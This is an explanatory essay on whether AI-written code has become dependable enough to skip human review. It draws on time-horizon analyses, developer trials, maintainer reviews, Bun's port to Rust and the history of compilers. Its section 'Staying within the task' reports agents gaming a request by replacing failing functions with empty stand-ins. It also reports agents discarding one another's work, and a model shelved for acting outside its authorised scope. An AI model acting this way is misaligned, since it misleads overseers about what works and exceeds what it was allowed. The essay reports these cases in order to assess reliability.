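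METR's logistic curve can pass through both points, with a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/99)^(1/β), or about 1/2,600, which puts it about 11 doublings below the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Opus 4.5's horizon with a constant chance of failure | On the logistic curve through its two points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min (1.6 doublings) | 27 min (3.4 doublings) |
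| 90% | 44 min (2.7 doublings) | 7 min (5.4 doublings) |
| 99% | 4 min (6.1 doublings) | 7 seconds (11.3 doublings) |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds (9.4 doublings) | 0.13 seconds (17 doublings) |

No software task takes a person 0.13 seconds, so the bottom of the right-hand column suggests that the curve extends well beyond its data.

Even the 27-minute figure is uncertain. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, explains that the 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In March 2026, METR also fixed a modelling mistake that had made its curves too shallow and its 80% horizons generally too short.

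A few failures on easy tasks can distort the whole curve. Barry changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, as expected. But the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper.

Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) distinguished 80% success on a task of typical difficulty from 80% success on a task picked at random. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, he estimated the horizon at about 110 minutes for the typical task and 5 minutes for the random one. A METR researcher replied that METR's own figure on the newer suite was 42 minutes. Moss had described METR's method as measuring the typical task, but later accepted that this was wrong. A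 user choosing what to delegate cares about the random task, for which the estimates of 5 and 42 minutes are still far apart.

### Where the failures come from

The poor fit for Opus 4.5 might mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of failure rise or fall over time. The chance fell for every model he tested, and fell faster for humans. Ord was convinced, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he withdrew his assumption that the chance of failure is constant.

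Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all one-hour tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, so it succeeds half the time overall, and its chance of failing per minute never changes within a task. On two-hour versions of the same tasks, its chances are 81% and 1%, an average of 41%, where Ord's formula gives 25%. On 15-minute versions, the average is 77%, where the formula gives 84%. The agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the formula predicts, even though its risk of failure per minute doesn't fall during any task.

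Repeated attempts suggest that such differences between tasks are large. Zhao cites a finding that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of attempts, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Another analysis he cites found that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, compared with a factor of four if the chance of failure per minute were the same in every task.

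Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the analysis suggested that the risk rises, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm. If failures mostly come from particular tasks, a team can gain a lot by learning to recognise those tasks, whereas random failures are better handled by adding checks or running the agent again.

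### Why 99% is a guess

Nobody has measured success rates near 99% on these tasks, so the 6.1 and 11 doublings are both extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues did not think they could confidently measure even a 95% horizon with their limited set of tasks.

In its note, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Its newer suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Even 300 would be barely enough, since an agent that fails 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all of them. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

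The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the existing data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull. One of Barry's alternatives caps the success rate at 99.5%, on the grounds that even people make mistakes on trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. If he is right about the cap, an agent could not reach 99.9% however many times its horizon doubled, unless better models also raised the cap.

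Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Matching the standard to the claim

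To count as reliable, a system must work well enough for people to drop whichever human check is unnecessary according to the claim. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish a coding assistant, whose user approves the work before it takes effect, from a system that acts alone. Success on 90% of tasks may be plenty for an assistant but unacceptable for a system that acts alone.

| Claim | Suitable standard |
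|---|---|
| AI will write most of the code | None. Count the merged lines. |
| AI will complete whole tasks, with people still reviewing them | The share of tasks whose results maintainers accept, or a time horizon at a stated success rate. |
| AI will do these tasks dependably | Success on repeated attempts and on reworded requests, as well as a high success rate across different tasks. |
| AI's code will need no human review | The compiler standard, judged by serious defects after release in code that nobody read. |
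| Companies will no longer need engineers | A count of jobs. Reliable code is not enough. |

Human performance is a suitable standard for only some of these predictions. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which an AI system is more reliable than the people who tried them. This suits a claim like Zuckerberg's, about an agent as good as a mid-level engineer. But by Ord's reading of METR's data, the people METR timed succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks, and METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The standard also does not suit a prediction that code review will end, because companies review their engineers' code and would need to review the code of an agent that merely matched those engineers.

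Most people who make these predictions give no success rate, so the predictions can be read strictly or leniently. Suppose someone says that AI code will need no review by the end of 2027. A lenient reading could require one large company, named in advance, to merge most of its code unread for the last six months of that year, with no more serious defects per thousand changes than in the last six months when people reviewed the changes. A strict reading could require the same of most large software companies. Even a time horizon of several weeks wouldn't show whether either standard had been met, because METR's curve doesn't show how often the agent fails on the small changes that make up much of a day's work.

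## How dependable AI-written code was at each date

A prediction that AI's code would need no review by the end of 2025 was a claim about the systems of late 2025. A scorer should therefore go by when the AI did the work, even if the results arrived after the deadline. Studies take months to run and publish, so the best evidence about a date usually appears well after it. For example, METR (2026) reported in March 2026 on whether maintainers would accept AI-written changes, but the newest model it tested came out in September 2025.

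The main studies measure how long programmers take, which changes maintainers accept, how often teams undo a change, or how much software people release. All of these measures could miss a security flaw like the password leak on the shop's login page. The studies don't apply the compiler standard, which would mean counting serious defects after release in code that nobody had read.

### Before 2025

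Early trials mostly timed programmers on small exercises. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes one in which programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as fast as they could. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, produced a 56% speedup in that trial. It also points out that the server was very basic, that the programmers could see the tests it had to pass, and that the model had probably learned from a lot of similar code. Another trial it cites, also on an artificial task, found a 21% speedup. These results were encouraging for small programs written from scratch, but they didn't show whether AI could safely change a large one.

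### Early 2025: slower with AI

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to them for five years on average. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do, such as bug fixes and new features, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

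The programmers completed 246 tasks and recorded how long each one took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The projects had high standards, so these times included the work of making AI-written code acceptable to a maintainer.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

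Unreliable code seems to have been part of the reason AI slowed the programmers down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up that code took 9% of their time. They complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge people pick up from years on a project, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including low reliability, but had too little data to be confident about any one of them.

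They also warned against generalising from their results, which are compatible with large speedups on small, new projects or for people working on unfamiliar code. In early tests on some of the same projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the main part of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

Another problem is that one participant kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The participant, who described this in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, also thought that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

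### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it explained why it didn't trust them. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

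By then many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Some worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their recorded times hard to interpret.

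A trial can miss most of the speedup from AI if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%, though the average across all ten is 31%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't say by how much. It did not withdraw the 2025 result, but thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is good evidence for judging claims that came due in mid-2025, at least for experienced programmers on mature projects, but poor evidence for later ones.

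Asking programmers how much time AI saves them is cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) did this in a March 2026 survey. It calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, mainly because people struggle with complicated questions about quantities. The programmers in the first trial, for example, wrongly thought AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Even an accurate measure of speed is only indirect evidence of how dependable the code is. A programmer can save half a day by letting an agent write the code and still need to read every line.

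### What maintainers would merge

METR's March 2026 report tests dependability more directly. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked for fairness, though many of its tests were later found to be faulty (*How numerical forecasts of coding progress came out*). METR asked four maintainers from three projects whether they would merge AI-written changes to those projects, covering 95 tasks. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and weren't told which of the changes they saw came from AI. For the main results, they reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as failures.

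Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The jobs were mostly small, with the original human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

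The maintainers rejected code for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. The maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's code barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them with badly written code. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

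METR also converted the results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. The size of these gaps is uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate beyond its data. The figures based on maintainers' decisions also seem not to be adjusted for strictness, and without that adjustment even the human-written changes would have succeeded only 68% of the time. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but most of that difference disappears if the comparison includes only the leading model at each date.

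Human contributors usually get comments and a chance to fix their work, but the agents had one attempt. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A single attempt is therefore too harsh a test of predictions that AI will do whole tasks with people reviewing the result, but it is about right for predictions that review will end, because an agent whose work nobody reads won't get comments to act on. Even then, poor style matters less to users than code that doesn't work. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the AI's changes look better than they were.

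### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit its staff's spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

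Output per active developer at the company rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. To isolate AI's effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but it could be biased because developers chose when to start using AI.

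The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra changes were not just old ones cut into smaller pieces. The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature.

This is some of the best evidence that AI-written code had become dependable enough for ordinary commercial work. He and colleagues take it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and there are good reasons not to conclude more. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the rise in total changes but still means more failures. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, and nobody can tell from the data whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", but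 it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. None of these measures covers the harm an undetected fault might do.

Human review also declined during the study. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Many of those reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

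Human scrutiny fell sharply, but reverts didn't rise as a share of all pull requests. The code may no longer have needed as much reading, the automated reviewers may have been catching the mistakes, or the mistakes may not have come to light yet. To score a prediction about the end of review, someone would need to know whether unreviewed changes did worse than the others, and a company-wide revert rate can't show that.

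### From code to released software

Merged code must still be released before it becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

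Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes, a rise of 180%. The further the work was from typing code, the smaller the gain:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
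| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. How far one can stand in for the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. At that value, the two are poor replacements for each other. In a simplified version with one stage, where code and human effort start out equal and have equal weight, output is

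Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort. (The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.) If H stays at 1, doubling C from 1 to 2 raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

The human effort in this model includes deciding what to release and when, as well as checking, so slow releases don't prove that the code was bad. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from use. They found more new applications in most of the four online stores they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't risen in any store, and a growing share of them attracted hardly any users. The data can't show whether many of the new applications were poor or people hadn't found them yet. At most, the study is evidence against the claim that AI had taken over the whole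 job of producing software by early 2026.

### The port of Bun

The strongest single case for dependable AI code comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Bun was written in the language Zig, and mistakes in handling memory caused crashes and leaks. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to port it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he thought a small team would need a year to translate them. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

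This is probably the 11-day rewrite that Boris Cherny described as following a single instruction, but Sumner described doing much more. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide himself, and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. He ran about 50 separate workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and spent most of the 11 days watching their output for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions and had the agents redo the work rather than correcting the code by hand.

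Nobody read all of the new code. The pull request added more than a million lines, which would take one person about a working year to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner relied on tests and the compiler instead. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, each a statement about what the program should do. The tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so they worked on the new version too. At one stage the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through.

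Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to find errors in it. Before one merge, a reviewer caught code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program.

Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and by 14 May the tests had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than any on the project's public release page, which supports Sumner's account (Willison, 19 July 2026).

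So a product that many programmers use every day runs a very large body of code that no person had read in full. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model. His remark that few people noticed the switch also doesn't show how many defects the code has, and he published it only three weeks afterward.

The task was also unusually easy to check, because Sumner could compare the result with a complete original and test it against a million assertions about how it should behave. The port is good evidence that by mid-2026 AI could translate well-tested software without line-by-line human review. It is much weaker evidence about new features, because somebody first has to decide what correct behaviour is.

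### Staying within the task

An agent can write correct code and still be unreliable if it does things nobody asked for. About two minutes into the full run of the Bun port, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This met the wording of the request but not its purpose, much as McCarthy's agent did when it returned "true". Sumner added a rule for the AI reviewers and says the problem stopped within a few hours.

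Those mistakes did little harm because Sumner was watching and could start again. The risk grows as agents get more access to other systems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Reading the pull request gives little protection against this kind of failure, because a reviewer sees the code an agent proposes but may be unable to see what else the agent did while writing it. Benchmarks that test only the finished code also miss those actions. That is a good reason to score rule-breaking separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

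### Review in October 2026

People would presumably have stopped reviewing AI's code if they trusted it completely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined reviews of public GitHub code at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI.

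That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it. The review rate for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024.

Other open-source projects seem to review AI-assisted code less strictly. In the sample behind *On Autopilot?* (January 2026), most pull requests that a person and an AI produced together closed without explicit review. Occasional contributors got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite if maintainers were matching their scrutiny to the risk.

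Review rates are therefore a poor guide to code quality. At He and colleagues' company, review declined as the work exceeded what reviewers could handle, and the same could happen elsewhere without the code becoming more reliable. Someone who predicted the end of review might then appear right because teams were overloaded.

### The evidence by date

The right-hand column gives the strongest claim that the evidence supports for each period. A prediction whose deadline fell between two rows should be judged by the models available on that date, which may have been better than those in the earlier row.

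| When the AI did the work | Best evidence | What people could trust without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Timed trials on small exercises, such as the HTTP server. | Nothing established. The trials measured speed. |
| February to June 2025 | Becker and colleagues' trial: experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. | Not changes to large, mature projects. |
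| Mid-2024 to September 2025 | METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. | Not even small bug fixes that had passed their tests. |
| To April 2026 | He and colleagues' company: output doubled, human review fell to 68% of changes, and the revert rate didn't rise. | Possibly some everyday commercial changes, with automated review. The rate of serious defects is unknown. |
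| May to July 2026 | Sumner's port of Bun, in use inside Claude Code since June. | A translation of existing software, with a very thorough test suite, AI reviewers and a person supervising the process. |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. | Not an agent's conduct outside its task, even with a leading developer's newest model. |
| October 2026 | Review rates in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. | No new category of work. Most changes at these organisations still got a human review. |

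## Claims about automatic programming before 2021

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote out a computer's instructions one at a time, either as numbers or in an assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. "Automatic programming" then meant any software that took over part of this work. The first predictions that machines would make coding unnecessary were about compilers, which produce such instructions. By October 2026, programmers had long since stopped reading what compilers produce, but they were still reviewing most AI-written changes.

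### What IBM promised in 1954

In November 1954 a small team at IBM, led by John Backus, circulated its plan for Fortran. A scientist would write something close to ordinary algebra, and a compiler would turn it into instructions for the 704, IBM's next large computer. The team predicted that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and cut the cost of solving a problem by more than half (IBM, 1954).

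IBM listed "coding" separately from analysis and programming, so the word covered only writing out the instructions once somebody had worked out the method. *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of notes from MIT, classed coding, typing and debugging, but not analysis or planning, as routine work that a computer might do. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (1955), Hopper recommended automatic coding to reduce costs but said the computer could not help with analysis.

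The promised saving came from eliminating coding and debugging. IBM estimated that, of every dollar spent on a problem, a little under 25 cents went to analysis and programming, a little over 25 cents to people's time for coding and debugging, about 25 cents to computer time for debugging, and about 25 cents to running the finished program. Without coding and debugging, the same problem would cost less than 50 cents.

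IBM released Fortran in April 1957. Eighteen months later, Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that Fortran had cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter of its former level. That work had usually made up between half and three-quarters of a job's total cost, so the whole job would now cost between 44% and 63% of what it used to. IBM's forecast therefore came true for some jobs and fell short for others. The figures come from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary, because most users had no accurate records.

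IBM had also claimed that compiled programs would run about as fast as hand-written ones. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) describes this claim as "more of faith than of knowledge", but users found that it was true.

The prediction about debugging failed, and Backus later called it "hopelessly optimistic". The team had believed it enough that they planned no special way of finding errors and suggested that programmers check a program by working backwards from the Fortran formulas to the original problem. The first release was poor at catching badly formed statements, and IBM soon had to improve it. *FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) still described the aim as programs as good as a human coder's "but without the errors". A compiler can avoid the slips a human coder makes in writing out instructions, but it can't detect that a scientist has chosen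 the wrong formula.

The 1954 claim was false if read strictly to mean that almost nobody would need to code or debug. A more lenient reading, that computers would write most of the machine instructions and greatly reduce the cost, was true by late 1958, when Fortran was producing more than half of the instructions for 66 of the machines.

The Fortran team was much too optimistic about when its compiler would be ready. In talks to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, the team said it would take about six months, and they kept giving that estimate until they finished. Counting from January 1955, it took 27 months, a lateness ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) of 4.5. Someone who repeated the estimate every month would have been wrong 21 times in a row and then right six times, so a customer who had learned to ignore it would have been unprepared when Fortran arrived.

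### The sceptics of the 1950s

Most customers at those talks did not believe the team and especially doubted that compiled programs could be fast. They had good reason to, because earlier automatic programming systems had made computers run five or ten times slower, and some promoters had described their systems as having almost human powers of understanding.

Programmers' pride also contributed to the scepticism. *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976) describes programmers as a "priesthood" who thought that writing an efficient program took a kind of invention no mechanical process could manage. Their belief was also a forecast, and Fortran proved it wrong within a few years. The sceptics had mostly doubted the claim about speed, which turned out to be right, but the claim about debugging failed.

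### How people came to trust compilers

One of Backus's examples from 1958 shows what a compiler does. To find a root of a quadratic equation, a programmer could write:

(−(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 − A*C))/A

SQRTF takes a square root, * means "times" and ** means "to the power of". The Fortran compiler turned the formula into instructions that calculated B/2.0 once, although it appears twice, and squared it by multiplying it by itself instead of using a slower general method for powers. The rules of the language determined what the instructions had to calculate, even though they did not follow the formula step by step.

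Even the compiler's designers didn't trust it at first. In *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus recalls that in the summer and autumn of 1956, the compiler rearranged programs so thoroughly that the team often thought it had made a mistake. They would then study the instructions carefully and realise they were correct.

In April 1957 an early customer, a laboratory run by Westinghouse, received an unlabelled box of about 2,000 punched cards and guessed that it was Fortran. The staff loaded the cards and tried a test program. The compiler identified a statement that was missing a comma. They added the comma and got 28 pages of results, which were correct except for a few layout errors. Backus thought this was probably the laboratory's last trouble-free run for a long time.

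Customers found bugs in the compiler throughout that summer and reported them by telegram, letter and telephone. The team traced each bug and sent correction cards to every site.

Faults were also easier to trace because a working compiler goes through the same steps each time it translates the same program. In a memoir of early Fortran, Van Gardner describes a program that sometimes compiled and sometimes didn't. He added up the contents of the computer's memory at the end of each stage of a good run and saved the totals. He then had the machine check later runs against them and stop at the first difference, which showed the stage that was failing.

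People took up Fortran quickly. In April 1958, a year after its release, more than half of 26 surveyed sites used it for most of their problems. That spring IBM released Fortran II, which let programmers compile parts of a program separately. General Motors' research laboratories then used Fortran for virtually all of their application programming, according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from the same conference as Backus's talk.

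Nobody seems to have recorded when programmers stopped reading the compiler's output. Most had probably stopped checking every instruction within 18 months of the release, since each Fortran statement produced about seven machine instructions on average, and a fourfold saving would be hard to explain if programmers were still reading them all. Some continued to look at compiled code for decades, often to find instructions that wasted time.

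Programmers also didn't have to trust the compiler with everything. Backus and Heising (1964) note in *FORTRAN* that programmers could write any part that didn't suit Fortran II in symbolic machine code. According to Haldar, once concerns about speed had faded, programmers worried about losing control over the machine, and compilers' listings and error messages helped reassure them.

### Why an agent is harder to trust

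Several people, including Adam Wolff of Anthropic, have compared AI-written code to a compiler's output. Trail of Bits objected that a request in English leaves most of the details open. By contrast, Fortran's 1956 manual described the whole language in 51 pages, so a customer and IBM could usually agree on whether the compiler had made a mistake.

Suppose a shop asks two coding agents to give regular customers 10% off. One counts anyone with three previous orders as a regular customer, while the other requires an account. Only one applies the discount to delivery. Both programs could run without errors and still charge the same customer different prices. The shop can't tell which is right by looking for bugs, because it hasn't decided who counts as a regular customer or whether the discount covers delivery.

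An agent can also produce different code for the same request, so its past successes are weaker evidence of reliability than a compiler's. Nobody can send out a correction card that stops an agent from misunderstanding a certain kind of request. Developers can retrain the model, but the new version may make different mistakes.

Programmers who stopped reading machine instructions still read, checked and debugged their Fortran. If nobody reads an agent's code, people may be left with only a request that is too vague to check anything against. Scenarios like those McCarthy's team writes can partly solve this problem.

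Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is the recent case most like compiling, because his agents were translating between two languages with fixed rules. People might come to trust AI on tasks this well specified, much as they came to trust compilers.

### From COBOL to the fifth generation

Later claims went further than those made about Fortran. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science teacher, collects most of the claims below. The quotation from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, also appears in a study of old AI forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

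| Who and when | Claim or aim | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers of COBOL, a language for business, 1959–60 | A language close to English and "suitable for inexperienced programmers". | None | More people learned to program, but managers still don't write COBOL. |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do". | 1980 | No machine could do this by 1980, or by 2020. |
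| James Martin, 1981 | *Application Development Without Programmers*, the title of a book. | None | Spreadsheets, database languages and report builders let people do more for themselves. Demand for programmers grew. |
| The creator of The Last One, a program that wrote other programs, 1981 | "The last human-produced program that needs to be written". | At once | People continued to write programs. |
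| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Computers that reason in logic and converse in something close to ordinary language. | 1992 | A commercial failure. Ordinary computers overtook its specialised machines within the decade. |
| Ezra Ben-Kochav, in the Israeli newspaper *Maariv*, 1987 | Programming is a shrinking part of computing. The headline called it a profession with no future. | None | The profession grew enormously. |

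Half of these claims have no date, so they can't be marked wrong for missing one. The claim about COBOL is better described as an aim than a forecast. COBOL met that aim if its designers only wanted more people to program, but not if they wanted managers to write their own software.

Simon's claim is weaker in context than it sounds on its own. He was discussing what machines would technically be able to do, and he expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, including those that involve dealing with others face to face. But he thought programmers were more likely to disappear as an occupation than to become a powerful elite, because computers would learn to program themselves.

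American job figures only slightly support this idea. In 2000 the United States had about 700,000 computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design, and about as many software developers, who also work out what to build. By 2019 it had 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers, so the two occupations together had grown by about half. Computers that program themselves can't explain the decline in programmers, because it came before AI was writing much code.

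The tools of the 1980s were more limited than advertised. A user of The Last One chose options from menus, and the tool wrote the code in BASIC. It could save a lot of work on the kinds of program its menus covered, but it was no help with other kinds.

Some researchers had more modest aims. Charles Rich and Richard Waters began work on the Programmer's Apprentice at MIT in the mid-1970s. They intended it to handle routine details while a person made the larger decisions and checked its work, which is close to how many people use coding agents now.

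### Parnas and Brooks

In 1985 David Parnas, a software researcher, argued that automatic programming had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. Nothing in the table contradicts him, and he was right about Fortran, COBOL and the tools of the early 1980s. They let people write less, but somebody still had to state precisely what the computer should do.

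But his claim is hard to disprove. If English counts as a higher-level language, the claim fits agents that work from English and almost any future system that takes instructions. It can fail only if a "language" must have fixed rules, as Fortran did, in which case coding agents are an exception.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a major IBM operating system, made a forecast that was much easier to test. In 1986 he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. He distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is working out what it should do and how its parts fit together, from the accidental difficulty of putting that into a form a computer can run. If a tool removes a share *a* of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, productivity rises by a factor of

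1 / (1 − a)

To reach ten, *a* has to be 90%. Brooks didn't think that accidental difficulties still took up that much of a programmer's time.

His prediction held, since no single tool of the next ten years can plausibly be credited with a tenfold gain. Even Ben-Kochav, who thought the new tools were making programmers unnecessary, said only that they halved the time a project took.

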